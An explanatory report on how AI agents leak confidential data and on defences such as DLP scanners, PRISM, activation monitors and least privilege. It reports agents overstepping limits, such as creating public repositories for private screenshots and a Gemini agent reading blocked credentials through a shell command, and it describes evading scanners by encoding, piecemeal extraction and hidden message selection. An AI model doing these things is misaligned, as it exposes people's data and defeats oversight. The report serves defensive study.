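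The leak rate also rose steadily as Tapwal and colleagues lengthened the chain from one agent to four. This seems to conflict with AgentLeak, where teams of agents leaked less in their final answers than single agents did. The difference may arise because every agent in the chain adds its output to a shared context that all later agents read, whereas an AgentLeak coordinator delegates tasks to workers and can leave details from the workers out of its answer.

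### Leaks by coding agents in 2026

Two incidents from autumn 2026 show similar mistakes outside the laboratory. In September, the security company Glow published *PixelLeak*, an investigation of screenshots that coding agents had put on GitHub, a site where developers store and review code. *PixelLeak* reports more than 13,000 internal images from over 300 organisations.

The leaks began with ordinary requests from developers to change a program's appearance and attach screenshots for the colleagues reviewing the change. GitHub lets people attach images in a web browser, but not through the text-based command line the agents used. Many agents instead created a public repository, a project folder that anyone can open, and linked to the images there.

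Glow reproduced the mistake with Claude Opus 5. In its written reasoning, the agent noted that the original repository was private and that images stored there would appear broken to reviewers. It then created a public repository. In terms of contextual integrity, the agent shared the right information with the right recipients, but through a channel that also made it available to everyone else.

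At a manufacturer with more than 100,000 employees, the images included a utility company's billing records. At a software vendor, several engineers' agents saved the workaround as a skill, and within a week more than a dozen agents were using it on every development task. They uploaded over a thousand screenshots and recordings, along with descriptions of unreleased features. In about a third of the affected organisations, developers were running gitshot, a small open-source tool that publishes screenshots in this way.

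Security teams had little chance of noticing, because in 93 percent of cases Glow found images in a repository under an employee's own username, outside the company's GitHub account. Glow also warns that scanners read only text, so they would miss a customer record in a screenshot. It advises companies to search the personal accounts of current and former employees who have worked on private code.

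In the second incident, from November, the coding assistant was doing a routine code review and read too many settings when it could not find a configuration file. Udinmwen reported that the exposed data included production passwords and HR tokens, credentials that software uses in place of a password. This was a failure of data minimisation at the point of reading. Udinmwen also reported that agents lack institutional memory and ignore past warnings, which may help explain why the assistant kept making the same mistake.

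Another discovery the same month involved credentials that an agent's own software had saved. When a user approves a command in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and chooses not to be asked again, the program saves the command, including any password in it. The Hacker News' *Claude Code's “Don't Ask Again” File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026) reported that the security company Apiiro had found 2,539 credentials from such commands in 1,994 public repositories.

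### What privacy instructions achieve

The easiest response to these mistakes is to add a privacy instruction to the agent's prompt, and a detailed one can help a good deal. *Privacy in Action* (2025), which introduced PrivacyChecker, had the model identify the sender, recipient, subject and terms of each possible disclosure and judge it before writing. This reduced GPT-4o's leak rate on PrivacyLens from 33 to 8 percent while keeping its answers helpful. Zharmagambetov and colleagues also reduced leakage in AgentDAM with a prompt.

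A general request for privacy is less reliable. In CIMemories, models that received one tended to share everything or nothing, although the task required them to choose which attributes to share. A direct prohibition can also fail. Ogundoyin and Ikram cite MAGPIE, a benchmark in which agents negotiate with each other. Leakage there reached 56 percent despite explicit instructions not to disclose the information. El Yagoubi and colleagues add that agents often disregard privacy instructions when they coordinate with other agents. None of these results involved an attacker. A manipulative correspondent can word a request so that the agent never applies the instruction, as Emily did with her shared page.

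The company should still tell its assistant what each kind of recipient may know, for example that couriers receive dates and addresses but no reasons. Such an instruction takes little effort and prevents some mistakes. It does not affect files that the surrounding software writes by itself, such as Claude Code's list of approved commands. It also depends on someone foreseeing the disclosure, and few developers would have thought to forbid an agent from creating a public repository to show a colleague a screenshot.

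## Scanning outgoing text with patterns and labels

Companies used data loss prevention (DLP) software long before they had agents, mostly to check email, file transfers, stored files and employees' computers. *PROMPTSHIELD* (Keleş, 2026) points out that this software does not inspect what employees type into a language model. Cloudflare and Microsoft now offer scanners for that text. Old and new products detect sensitive data with much the same methods, each suited to a different kind of data.

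### How a scanner decides

A regular expression is a pattern that describes the form of text. Cloudflare's *PII detection*, the documentation for a prompt scanner, gives the example `EMP-[0-9]{6}`, which matches an employee ID made up of the letters EMP, a hyphen and six digits. Many access keys also begin with fixed characters, such as AKIA for Amazon's cloud service. A pattern for card numbers might match any sixteen digits, including those of an order number.

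A checksum removes most of these false matches. The last digit of a card number depends on the others through a rule called the Luhn formula. Payment companies use 4111 1111 1111 1111 as a test number, and a scanner would check it like this:

1. Starting from the right, double every second digit. Seven of the 1s become 2s, and the 4 becomes 8. (If doubling gives a two-digit number, subtract 9.)
2. Add up the doubled digits: 7 × 2 + 8 = 22.
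3. Add the eight digits that stayed the same, all of them 1s: 22 + 8 = 30.
4. Accept the number if the total is a multiple of 10, as 30 is.

If the last digit were 2, the total would be 31 and the number would fail the check. One in ten random sixteen-digit numbers passes by chance, so the scanner will still flag some order numbers.

Passwords and many keys have no fixed form, so scanners look for strings that seem random. They measure entropy, the average unpredictability of the characters, as H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is character i's share of the string. The word "password" scores 2.75 bits per character, and a string of twenty different characters scores 4.32. A rule might flag any long string that scores above a threshold between these values. But version-control software gives every saved change a random-looking code of forty hexadecimal digits. A secret key written in hexadecimal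 has about the same entropy as these codes, so no threshold can separate them.

Exact matching looks for the company's own records. The company puts its customers' phone numbers into a standard form and runs each through a hash function, which turns it into a code that is hard to reverse. The scanner does the same with phone numbers in outgoing text and compares the codes. It can then recognise customers' numbers and ignore all others without keeping a readable copy of the database. It misses new customers' numbers until the company updates the list.

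Document fingerprinting detects longer passages copied from a confidential document, such as a contract. The software hashes overlapping runs of words from the contract, keeps some of the hashes, and flags any outgoing text that produces enough of the same ones. It should recognise a copied page, but it could easily miss a single price from the contract.

A sensitivity label is a tag such as "Confidential" that a person or program attaches to a file or email. A DLP rule can act on the tag without examining the content, which makes labels useful for business plans and other secrets with no recognisable form. However, the tag is attached to the whole file, so it may be lost when an agent copies a paragraph into a message. *Copilot Created the Document* (Kusenberg, 2026) reports a partial fix by Microsoft, in which files generated by Microsoft 365 Copilot since July 2026 inherit the highest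 label in the data it used.

Names of people have no fixed form either. Named-entity recognition uses a trained model to mark words that seem from context to be names, places or dates. Presidio, a free tool from Microsoft, combines it with regular expressions, checksums and word lists. Some newer detectors instead give the text to a language model with a description of what to find.

### Where the scanner can sit

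A scanner can check text at several points in the agent loop, and each has a blind spot:

| Position | What the scanner can check | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | What the employee types | Anything the agent fetches later or memorised in training |
| Tool results | Database rows, emails and pages entering the context | Whether the agent will pass them on, and to whom |
| Tool arguments | The recipient and text of an email before it goes out | Calls that run on the supplier's servers, and what a tool's own code does |
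| Final answer | The text for the user | Everything the agent has already sent through tools |
| Network | Traffic leaving the company's computers, including from a malicious tool package | Encrypted content, unless the company decrypts it, and requests from the supplier's servers |

For the support assistant, tool arguments are the most useful place to scan, because the scanner can check the text together with its destination. A scanner on tool results would constantly raise false alarms, since the assistant needs customers' addresses to do its job. A scanner on final answers has to finish before the browser displays anything, which Microsoft's clean-up step failed to do in SearchLeak.

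A product may cover several positions. In a notice to customers, Microsoft says a DLP policy can restrict several things in Copilot, including prompts, web searches, labelled files and emails, and emails from outside the company. Excluding outside emails would also reduce exposure to injected instructions like EchoLeak's, but Copilot could no longer answer questions about those emails.

### Recall on personal data

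Independent tests of the same detector can give very different results. *The effectiveness of personal data detection in LLM-based Conversational Agents* (Paracuellos, Such et al.) reports tests of Presidio and three small language models on 156 real ChatGPT conversations containing 4,047 user prompts. *Detecting Contextually Sensitive Data with AI* (Telkamp, Rabier et al., 2025) reports tests of Presidio, Google's DLP service and several language models on table columns, the form in which the support assistant receives customer records. Both papers' results are for text that nobody had encoded or reworded.

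| Test | Detector | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations (Paracuellos and colleagues) | Presidio | 100% | 16% |
| | Three small language models | 33–37% | 18–22% |
| Table columns (Telkamp and colleagues) | Presidio | 25% | 20% |
| | Google Cloud DLP | 32% | 71% |
| | Qwen3 14B, a language model | 82% | 93% |

Presidio's perfect recall on conversations probably overstates its performance. The human labels use Presidio's own categories, and Paracuellos and colleagues list the study that produced the labels among those that used Presidio as a baseline or in labelling. If the labellers started from Presidio's findings, the test set would lack the items that Presidio misses. Its one visible error was classifying a passport number as an American driver's licence. Its low precision, which means that about five in six alarms were wrong, is easier to trust.

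The table test was harder in one respect, because each detector had to choose the right one of 27 types for a column and got no credit for noticing an identifier but giving it the wrong type. Telkamp and colleagues also ran a simpler test on 66 real tables, in which detectors only had to decide whether each column was sensitive. Presidio and Google's service each found a little over 60 percent of the sensitive columns, and only about half of the columns they flagged were sensitive.

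On the same question, Qwen3 14B found 97 percent of the sensitive columns with 57 percent precision. When it reconsidered each flagged column using the whole table, precision rose to 73 percent and recall fell to 94 percent. The rest of the table helps because an office address has the same form as a home address, and only the neighbouring columns show which it is.

Figures from vendors tend to be higher, but they also vary by type of data. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Model-agnostic PII detection with LLMs* reproduces a post by Amazon researchers who tested nine language-model detectors on 49,365 records. The detectors' F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, ranged from 74.9 to 83.1 percent. On one of the five datasets, an open model scored above 95 percent on social security, financial and ID numbers. The detectors were commonly weak on dates, scoring about 50 percent, partly because the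 test required them to mark exactly the right characters.

Confidential business text is even harder to detect, because it may contain no name or number to find. Keleş trained a small classifier to sort prompts into safe, risky and confidential, and it correctly classified 72.9 percent of 435 test prompts. It mostly confused safe prompts with risky ones. One example was a request to review salary distribution data for trends. The request contains no salary but refers to a confidential source.

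### Recall on passwords and keys

Secret scanners, which look for credentials, usually work on program code. *Argus* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared several of them on 97 cases from public code projects. Human reviewers had judged 57 of the cases to be real secrets and 40 to be false alarms.

| Detector | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Whispers | 20% | 100% |
| Gitleaks | 46% | 79% |
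| git-secrets | 64% | 71% |
| SpectralOps | 79% | 71% |
| GPT-4o, a language model | 93% | 72% |

Wang and colleagues collected the cases by running another scanner, TruffleHog, so the test contains only secrets that this pattern-based tool could find. It therefore cannot measure TruffleHog's recall, and it measures the other scanners' recall only on those secrets. The overall figures also don't show the large differences between types of key. Gitleaks, for example, detected only 10 percent of GitHub keys.

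TruffleHog did badly on another kind of text, the comments in the source files of scientific papers. In *You Have Been LaTeXpOsEd*, Dubniczky, Borsos and colleagues (2025) looked for secrets that scientists had left in these files. To choose a detector, they wrote 300 realistic snippets, some containing passwords or keys, and hid them among real comments from 1,000 papers. TruffleHog found 4 of the 50 credentials, while 22 of the 25 language models found at least 45.

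That benchmark favours language models because many of its credentials appear in ordinary sentences, such as a note giving a colleague the username and password for a project, while TruffleHog's patterns target keys with a recognisable form. But agents can also leak credentials in ordinary sentences. If the support assistant emails a supplier that the password is the office dog's name followed by 2019, no pattern for keys will match. A language model might notice, though some also raised many false alarms in the benchmark. Llama 4 Scout found all 50 credentials but wrongly reported 43 more.

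### Why most alarms are false

Secrets are rare in normal traffic, so even a good scanner can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a large company's agents make 1,000,000 tool calls, of which 100 carry a secret. The scanner has a recall of 90 percent and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless calls:

- It finds 90 of the secrets and misses 10.
- It also flags 1 percent of the 999,900 harmless calls, or 9,999.
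- Its precision is 90 / (90 + 9,999), or about 0.9 percent.

An employee who spends one minute on each of the 10,089 alarms will need 168 hours to check them all. If the scanner blocks calls automatically, it will interrupt about 10,000 legitimate calls to stop 90 leaks. Catching all 100 secrets would raise the share of correct alarms to only 1 percent. For half the alarms to be correct, the scanner could flag at most about one in 11,000 harmless calls.

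Scans of real conversations also produce many false alarms. *WildCode Revisited* (Khanmohammadi, Roy and colleagues, 2025) searched about 83,000 ChatGPT conversations containing code. Regular expressions flagged 1,380 of them for secrets. A trained classifier reduced these to 209, and a manual check confirmed 111, or 8 percent of the original alarms. Many of the false alarms were placeholders that ChatGPT had written for the user to replace with a real key. The classifier may have discarded some real secrets, since it was trained on artificial examples.

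Wang and colleagues had reviewers check 2,000 randomly chosen TruffleHog alarms from public code, and fewer than 3.4 percent were genuine. Two groups of rules, for GitHub and GitLab keys, produced 72.4 percent of all the alarms in the scan, and harmless forty-digit codes created by version-control software triggered many of these. An administrator who finds a rule that produces many false alarms can narrow it to remove a large share of them, but the scanner will then miss more real keys of that type.

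Another remedy is to find candidates with a fast scanner and have a language model judge them in context. Wang and colleagues' own system, Argus, does this with TruffleHog and GPT-4o. It reached 96 percent precision and 95 percent recall on their 97 cases, at a total cost of $2.21. But the second stage can only discard alarms, because it never receives the secrets that the first scanner missed. The test set contained no such secrets.

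### Where pattern scanning works well

Regular expressions are very fast. Dubniczky and colleagues ran more than 150 million searches in about 66 minutes on a laptop, or roughly 38,000 a second. In the conversation test, Presidio averaged 0.12 seconds per prompt, while the small language models took 9 to 24 seconds on a data-centre processor. At that speed, an agent that makes nine tool calls would wait at least 80 seconds for checks. Some newer models are much faster. The Amazon researchers estimated that their fastest model takes 0.43 seconds per record.

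A pattern also gives the same result every time it checks the same text, and an administrator can see which rule raised an alarm and correct it. The language models in Paracuellos and colleagues' test sometimes returned malformed or invented findings. Even on a setting meant to make its output consistent, only 209 of Llama 3.2's 1,627 results were meaningful. A language model might also obey an instruction hidden in the text it checks, which a regular expression cannot do.

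DLP software can also record each match, including the rule, the time and the action taken, so that a company can investigate a leak even if the scanner only observes. Cloudflare recommends choosing actions by category. It warns that a rule against all personal data will catch the names, dates and places in normal conversation, and suggests that a customer support chatbot block card and social security numbers but ignore names and dates. The company could start its support assistant with the same rules and also block access keys.

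### Data that never reaches the scanner

A scanner that receives all the text in a laboratory test may receive only part of it in a working system. Cloudflare's custom patterns, for instance, scan only a limited portion of each request, and the size of that portion depends on the customer's subscription. An agent's requests grow as its context accumulates, so a customer record from a late tool result could fall outside the scanned portion.

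File formats create other gaps, as with the screenshots in PixelLeak. In Wang and colleagues' test, Gitleaks, git-secrets, Whispers and SpectralOps all missed the four secrets in .properties files, a common text format for program settings, although TruffleHog had found them. Telkamp and colleagues report that language models also missed personal data stored as codes, such as a number standing for a person's race.

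A rule based on labels cannot protect an unlabelled file. Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026) reported on December 3 that Microsoft was planning to keep unlabelled sensitive files out of answers from Copilot Cowork, with release estimated for January 2027. The feature would rely on an earlier scan to classify files as sensitive, so it would not exclude sensitive files that the scan had missed.

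Bertram (2026), in *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP*, warns that a file can be labeled "Highly Confidential" while no DLP rule for Copilot checks for that label. Bertram adds that even with a working rule, information can leak through citations, file titles and documents that employees upload with a prompt.

A label's effect may also depend on the program. Briefly's *Copilot Chat bug bypasses DLP on 'Confidential' email* quotes Microsoft documentation stating that Copilot would ignore labelled content in certain Office programs but could still use it in Teams and Copilot Chat. By October 2026, one label setting blocked every feature that analyses content in Word, Excel and PowerPoint, according to Windows Forum's *Purview Sensitivity Labels Now Block All Office Content Analysis Features* (2026). The change applied automatically to existing labels, but only in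 supported versions of the programs.

### The Copilot label failure

In early 2026, Copilot summarised confidential emails even at companies that had both sensitivity labels and a data loss prevention (DLP) rule to keep the assistant away from labelled files. This use of DLP was fairly new. Companies had mostly used it to stop employees from sharing files with outsiders, according to Office 365 IT Pros' *Use Data Loss Prevention to Stop Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat* (2025).

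Customers reported the problem on January 21. In a February 3 advisory quoted in Office 365 IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), Microsoft attributed the problem to a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up labelled items from the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Other folders did not appear to be affected. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* notes that the exposed messages presumably included whole threads, and therefore other people's emails.

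Microsoft told ITPro that it had sent a configuration update to customers worldwide (*Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*). It said that nobody had gained access to anything they were not already authorised to see, because Copilot had returned users' own drafts and sent emails to them. The accounts therefore describe a failed safeguard rather than a known leak to outsiders. But the policy was meant to keep this text out of the model's context. Once there, the text could end up in a summary that an employee forwards, or be exposed by an attack like EchoLeak.

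The labels were correct but the software failed to act on them, so a more accurate detector would not have helped. The failure was also easy to overlook, and a writer for Office 365 IT Pros who worked in one of the affected organisations did not notice it at first. The same writer describes a simple test of the policy, in which the tester sends a confidential message about an invented "Project Bunny" and then asks Copilot about the project. With the policy working, Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the content. An administrator who repeats this test needs a labelled message in every folder, because a test using only the inbox would have passed throughout the failure.

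## Scanning text that has been encoded or reworded

Someone who wants to get a password past a scanner can put spaces in it or describe it in other words. DLP has always had this weakness, but exploiting it used to take effort and intent, whereas a language model rewrites text as part of its ordinary work. The support assistant may summarise a complaint, translate it for a supplier, spread the details over three emails or convert a customer record into the encoding a web service requires. If a complaint says that a customer has epilepsy, the assistant's summary may mention a seizure disorder, and a rule that looks for "epilepsy" will miss it.

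Rewriting also makes data theft harder to distinguish from ordinary work. *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (2026) notes that employees now routinely send plain text to outside AI services for summaries and code, so deliberate exfiltration can use the same interface and network path as a normal task.

### Eight ways to disguise a password

Tapwal and colleagues, who measured how passwords spread along a chain of agents, also tested how well detectors recognise a credential after its form changes. They compared ten setups, including one with no defence, on eight changes. Some changes only add characters, such as a space after every fourth character or a dot after each one. Others encode the text. Hexadecimal replaces each character with a two-digit code, and ROT13 moves each letter thirteen places along the alphabet, so AKIA, the start of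 many Amazon keys, becomes NXVN. The table shows the share of credentials detected under four of the changes.

| Detector | Unchanged | Space after every fourth character | Dot between characters | Hexadecimal | ROT13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruffleHog | 67.6% | 4.1% | 4.1% | 4.1% | 9.5% |
| detect-secrets | 98.6% | 4.1% | 97.3% | 91.9% | 97.3% |
| Presidio | 60.8% | 4.1% | 54.1% | 54.1% | 54.1% |
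| Span Tagger, a trained classifier | 85% | 48% | 1% | 0.5% | 5% |
| Language-model judge | 36.9% | 68% | 1% | 82% | 86% |
| PRISM | 100% | 95.9% | 95.9% | 100% | 98.6% |

TruffleHog fell below 10 percent on seven of the eight changes (the paper's text gives five, but its table shows seven). Its patterns match only when particular characters are next to each other, and almost any change separates or replaces those characters.

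The scanner detect-secrets relies on entropy, which explains why ROT13 hardly affected it. ROT13 always replaces a given letter with the same other letter, so the character frequencies, and therefore the entropy, stay the same. Spaces probably defeated detect-secrets because they split the password into pieces of four characters. Four different characters have an entropy of only 2 bits per character, which is lower than that of the word "password".

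The language-model judge did better on ROT13 than on unchanged passwords, possibly because an unreadable string stands out more than a password in an ordinary line of settings. Comparisons between detectors need some caution because Tapwal and colleagues probably tested them on different samples. The percentages for PRISM and the three pattern-based scanners all fit a sample of 74 credentials, but those for the judge and the classifier do not.

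A company could remove spaces and decode common formats before scanning. This should help against fixed changes like these eight, although removing spaces would also join separate words and numbers, creating false matches. Neither step would help with a translation or a summary, and an attacker could ask the model for an encoding the company had not thought of.

### PRISM and the model's token probabilities

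PRISM, Tapwal and colleagues' own system, monitors the model's token probabilities as well as its text. Before writing each token (a word or part of a word), a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In an ordinary sentence, many tokens are plausible, but when the model copies a password from its context, only one token is correct at each step, and the model usually gives it a probability close to 1.

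The entropy of these probabilities measures the model's uncertainty. If the model gives the correct token a probability of at least q, and its vocabulary has V tokens, then the entropy H satisfies

H ≤ h(q) + (1 − q) log₂(V − 1), where h(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q).

For a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and q = 0.9, the limit is about 2 bits, compared with a maximum of 15 bits when all tokens are equally likely. A model therefore cannot reliably copy a password while remaining uncertain about each token.

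A model can be certain of its output without leaking anything, such as when it copies an order number or writes a standard greeting. In Tapwal and colleagues' training tasks, entropy, which is lower when the model is more certain, averaged 9.4 percent of the maximum in outputs that leaked and 18.3 percent in those that did not. Both groups had a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points, so they overlapped heavily.

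PRISM combines entropy with 15 other signals, such as whether the text resembles a key, to give each token a risk score from 0 to 1. It lets tokens below 0.30 through, replaces those between 0.30 and 0.60 with a placeholder, and stops the agent if a token scores 0.60 or above.

Tapwal and colleagues tested several defenses on 2,000 software tasks, 71.2 percent of which leaked a secret without a defense. That share fell to 64.2 percent with TruffleHog, 63.1 percent with the judge, 43.3 percent with detect-secrets, 15 percent with the best trained classifier and zero with PRISM. But they also report a recall of only 0.712 for PRISM, which seems to mean that it missed more than a quarter of the leaks.

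The published recall figures were probably calculated with the wrong total. Without a defence, 1,424 tasks leaked, and PRISM stopped all of them, so its recall should be 1.0. Dividing by all 2,000 tasks instead gives 0.712, and the same division reproduces the published recall of every other defence except one.

Tapwal and colleagues give two other explanations for the gap. The first is that 0.712 counts only the leaks PRISM caught before a backup check looked for fragments of known secrets. But they also report that removing the backup check changed nothing, so it cannot have caught the rest. The second is that recall counts suspicious passages rather than whole tasks, which would make the match between 0.712 and 1,424 out of 2,000 a coincidence.

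The zero leak rate has limits of its own:

- **Encoded leaks.** Tapwal and colleagues counted a leak only when a secret appeared in plain text, so an agent that wrote one in ROT13 would have passed.
- **False alarms.** They report none in the main test, but 30.8 percent of the tasks that did not leak scored between 0.65 and 0.75, which is above the level at which PRISM stops the agent. In a smaller test of 200 tasks, its precision was 86 percent.
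- **Early stops.** In a breakdown of 25 interventions, PRISM first acted on the planning agent in 18, before any agent had retrieved a secret. It must have been reacting to something other than copying, perhaps the wording of the request, and it might also stop a legitimate task with similar wording.

PRISM's high scores on the eight changes are also weaker evidence than they appear. Tapwal and colleagues seem to have changed the credentials after the model had written them, since PRISM's average risk score stayed within 0.002 of its original value. Their evaluation excludes encoding by an attacker who adapts to the monitor. A model that encodes a credential in ROT13 itself may be less certain of each token than one that copies the credential, so PRISM might miss the leak.

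### Facts that have no fixed form

A scanner can search for a password as a string of characters, but facts such as a diagnosis, a legal strategy or an internal assessment are sensitive because of their meaning. Ogundoyin and Ikram tested a detector that, before they added a language model, used rules and two kinds of entity recognition. It found only 299 of 831 such context-dependent values (36.0 percent), compared with 85 percent of names, addresses and similar values and 65.1 percent of values with a recognisable format.

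Ogundoyin and Ikram then gave a language-model judge 60 examples. It found 39 of the 40 that contained a sensitive value and raised no false alarms on the other 20. The result is encouraging, but the sample is too small to establish much. The judge's false alarm rate could still be as high as 17 percent. Its recall could be anywhere from about 87 to nearly 100 percent (a 95 percent confidence interval). That range assumes the 40 were a random sample, but the researchers chose fixed shares of values that the rules had caught and missed.

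Larger tests also favour the judge over patterns. El Yagoubi and colleagues compared detection methods on 1,000 passages from their AgentLeak benchmark:

| Method | Recall | False alarms on harmless passages |
|---|---|---|
| Regular expressions for planted canaries | 8% | 0% |
| The same, with patterns for names and identifiers | 18% | 0.2% |
| Language-model judge | 92.6% | 6.2% |

About half of these passages contained a leak, far more than in normal traffic. At a false alarm rate of 6.2 percent, the judge would wrongly flag about 62,000 of every million harmless tool calls.

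When Ogundoyin and Ikram tested their complete system, including the judge, it let through 55.7 percent of the context-dependent values that it should have held back from the agents' traffic. In nearly all the failures, across every type of value, the detector had never flagged the value.

The scanner's position explains part of this. Ogundoyin and Ikram used the judge on messages, logs and other free text, but not on tool arguments. The rules also worked badly on tool arguments, where they found only 39.2 percent of values with a recognisable format, compared with 85.3 percent in messages between agents. The company should therefore measure recall on the support assistant's real tool calls rather than on ordinary prose.

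### Monitoring the model's internal activations

A model has to process a password before it can encode it. Some researchers therefore examine the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (Chauhan and Revankar, 2026) describes a detector, CIFT, that does this before the model writes anything. CIFT takes activations from the last quarter of the model's layers, at the end of the prompt, and measures how far they differ from those for 500 harmless prompts. A small classifier then predicts whether the model is about to disclose a credential. Encoding the credential later in the output should make little difference to this measurement.

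In a controlled test on Qwen 7B, CIFT scored an AUC of 0.998, compared with 0.73 for searching the output for the exact secret. The AUC is the probability that a detector gives a random attack a higher score than a random harmless case, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On a mixture of attacks from public benchmarks, CIFT detected 88 percent, wrongly flagged 1.5 percent of harmless prompts and added about one millisecond of delay. Chauhan and Revankar did not test credentials in tool arguments, which they call a severe blind spot because agents often use credentials there.

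In *MIRAGE*, Revankar, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on eight of nine ways of hiding text and tested it on the ninth, repeating this until each method had been left out once. The average AUC was between 0.975 and 1.000, depending on the model, so the detector could recognise unfamiliar encodings. The detector's worst published AUC, 0.762, was for information hidden in a paraphrased story on the Mistral 7B model. Choosing words to carry a hidden meaning is apparently more like ordinary writing than applying a cipher is.

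A fuller version then reached an AUC of 0.918 on 126 agent scenarios, 81 of them attacks, compared with 0.518 for a method that measured only how unusual the output text was. Most of the performance came from activations at the last token of the prompt, which differed depending on whether the model was about to do the encoding itself or send the text to a tool.

The monitor's false alarm rate on harmless encoding tasks varied widely by model, from 0 percent with Qwen 7B to 18.8 percent with Mistral 7B and 100 percent with Phi-3.5. Revankar and colleagues argue that some models do not distinguish internally between explaining an encoding and using it on a credential. A company would therefore have to test the monitor on its own model, and again whenever the model changes.

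Both studies used open models with at most 14 billion parameters, and Chauhan and Revankar worked on both, so other groups still need to confirm the results. A more immediate obstacle is that a company using a commercial model over the internet does not receive its activations, so only the supplier could run such a monitor.

### Counting what a conversation gives away

An attacker can get past any check that examines messages individually by asking for a password one character at a time. Chauhan and Revankar's second detector, NIMBUS, therefore keeps a running total of estimated leakage across the conversation. For each reply, a trained model estimates how much more closely the text fits the real secret than it fits 16 decoys. NIMBUS converts this estimate into bits, adds it to the total and blocks the reply if the total reaches a limit, set to 10 bits here.

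The leakage budget has to depend on how many possible values the secret has. Ten bits of information reduce the number of possibilities by a factor of about a thousand. A long random key would still be practically impossible to guess, but only about ten of the 10,000 possible four-digit PINs would remain.

In 50 invented conversations of 20 turns each, NIMBUS detected 90 percent of the attacks and blocked no harmless replies. On average, it detected an attack at the ninth turn. A safety classifier that checked each turn separately detected 12 percent. NIMBUS mostly missed conversations in which the attacker asked early and left before the total reached the budget. An attacker could also reset the total by starting a new conversation, unless the company keeps totals across sessions.

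NIMBUS tends to underestimate how much a reply discloses, so the actual leak may be larger than the total it reports. With 16 decoys, it can assign at most log₂ 17, or about 4.1 bits, to any one reply, even one that contains the whole password. It therefore needs another detector to catch large leaks.

*PlanTwin* (2026) sets a fixed limit on how much detail the model can receive about each stored object, instead of estimating leakage from the text. Its software withholds further details once the model reaches that limit. Over 58 consecutive tasks, the average performance score fell only from 0.773 to 0.767, but on coding tasks, which returned to the same objects, it fell from 0.753 to 0.520.

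### Choosing between the methods

| Method | What it can recognise | Added delay | Main cost | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns and entropy rules | Data in its usual form, and some encodings | 3 to 14 milliseconds per task | Staff time for false alarms | Outgoing text |
| Language-model judge | Paraphrases and summaries; encodings unreliably | From under a second to many minutes | A model call for every check | Outgoing text |
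| PRISM | A model copying a credential | About 6 milliseconds per task | Training, and changes to the software that runs the model | Token probabilities |
| Activation monitors | A model about to disclose or encode a credential | About 1 millisecond for CIFT | Training and testing for each model | The model's activations |
| NIMBUS | Slow leaks over many turns | Part of a combined check that takes 14 milliseconds | Training the estimator and storing totals | The secrets and the whole conversation |

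The judge's delay varies most. It averaged about 31 minutes per task in Tapwal and colleagues' test, probably because of their setup, since the fastest language-model detector in the Amazon researchers' test took under half a second per record. PRISM can run without token probabilities, using only text signals, but in a smaller test of that configuration it leaked secrets in 1.4 percent of tasks.

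If the support assistant runs on a supplier's model, the company can scan text with both patterns and a judge. Argus, the secret scanner built on GPT-4o, costs about 2.3 cents per case. At that price, judging the assistant's 1,000 emails a month would cost about $23, while judging a million tool calls would cost about $23,000. The company could therefore run patterns on every call and use the judge only for text going to outsiders.

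### When the scanner has nothing to compare

Suppose an assistant emails a supplier that a customer cannot lift anything heavy until spring. This detail may come from the customer's medical history or from a harmless delivery note, and a scanner that receives only the email cannot determine which, however well it interprets the wording. One remedy is to give the scanner the protected records too. *Black-Box Skill Stealing Attack from Proprietary LLM Agents* (2026) proposes such a check for confidential instruction files, because exact matching fails once a model translates or rewrites them. The check removes an answer if its meaning or wording is too close to the protected file.

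A monitor that reads every message perfectly can still miss information carried by the agent's choice of which message to send. Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages*, proved that a monitor generally cannot determine how much private information messages carry if it never receives the private data behind them. They also built an example with a small model that sent incident reports to the right team. The model drafted 16 versions of each message. A rule shared with the receiver assigned each version a "yes" or "no", and software sent the first version whose value matched a private yes-or-no fact.

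The receiver recovered the fact in all 8,192 test messages, and routing accuracy fell only from 98.9 to 98.6 percent. General-purpose monitors did no better than chance. A monitor designed around the selection rule could detect the scheme from 16 messages, with an AUC of 0.972. However, a subtler version of the scheme kept that monitor close to chance and still conveyed the fact in 97.7 percent of messages.

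## Restricting tools, destinations and credentials

Software outside the model can restrict a mail tool to a single recipient. This restriction applies whatever form the agent writes sensitive data in, whereas a scanner has to recognise the data to block it. The restriction follows the principle of least privilege, which says that a program should have only the access its task requires. A company can apply this principle to the data an agent reads, the tools it calls, the places it can reach and the passwords it uses, though each limit also prevents some legitimate work.

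### Giving the agent less data

If the runtime never fetches a record, the agent can't leak it from its context, whether by mistake or because of an attack. A database tool that accepts any query could return every customer's details to a support assistant. A narrower tool would take a ticket number and return only the name, order status and delivery date of the customer who opened that ticket. Injected instructions could still make the model request more, but the tool couldn't return it. The narrower tool would also prevent the assistant from checking whether other customers had reported the same fault.

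Restricting one tool fails if another can reach the same data. Willison describes an attack on Antigravity, Google's programming environment, whose file tools were blocked from opening a file containing Amazon credentials. The Gemini model's workaround was to print the file with a shell command, which runs directly on the computer.

### Separating reading from sending

A company can also divide the work so that no agent both reads untrusted text and sends messages. One agent reads the customer's email but has no tool that can contact anyone. It passes an order number and one of eight categories, such as "late delivery", to a second agent, which writes the reply. Software checks that the order belongs to the customer. An injected instruction doesn't fit into these fields, and the choice of category conveys at most three bits. However, the second agent can't respond to anything the categories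 leave out, such as a customer's explanation that nobody will be home until Friday.

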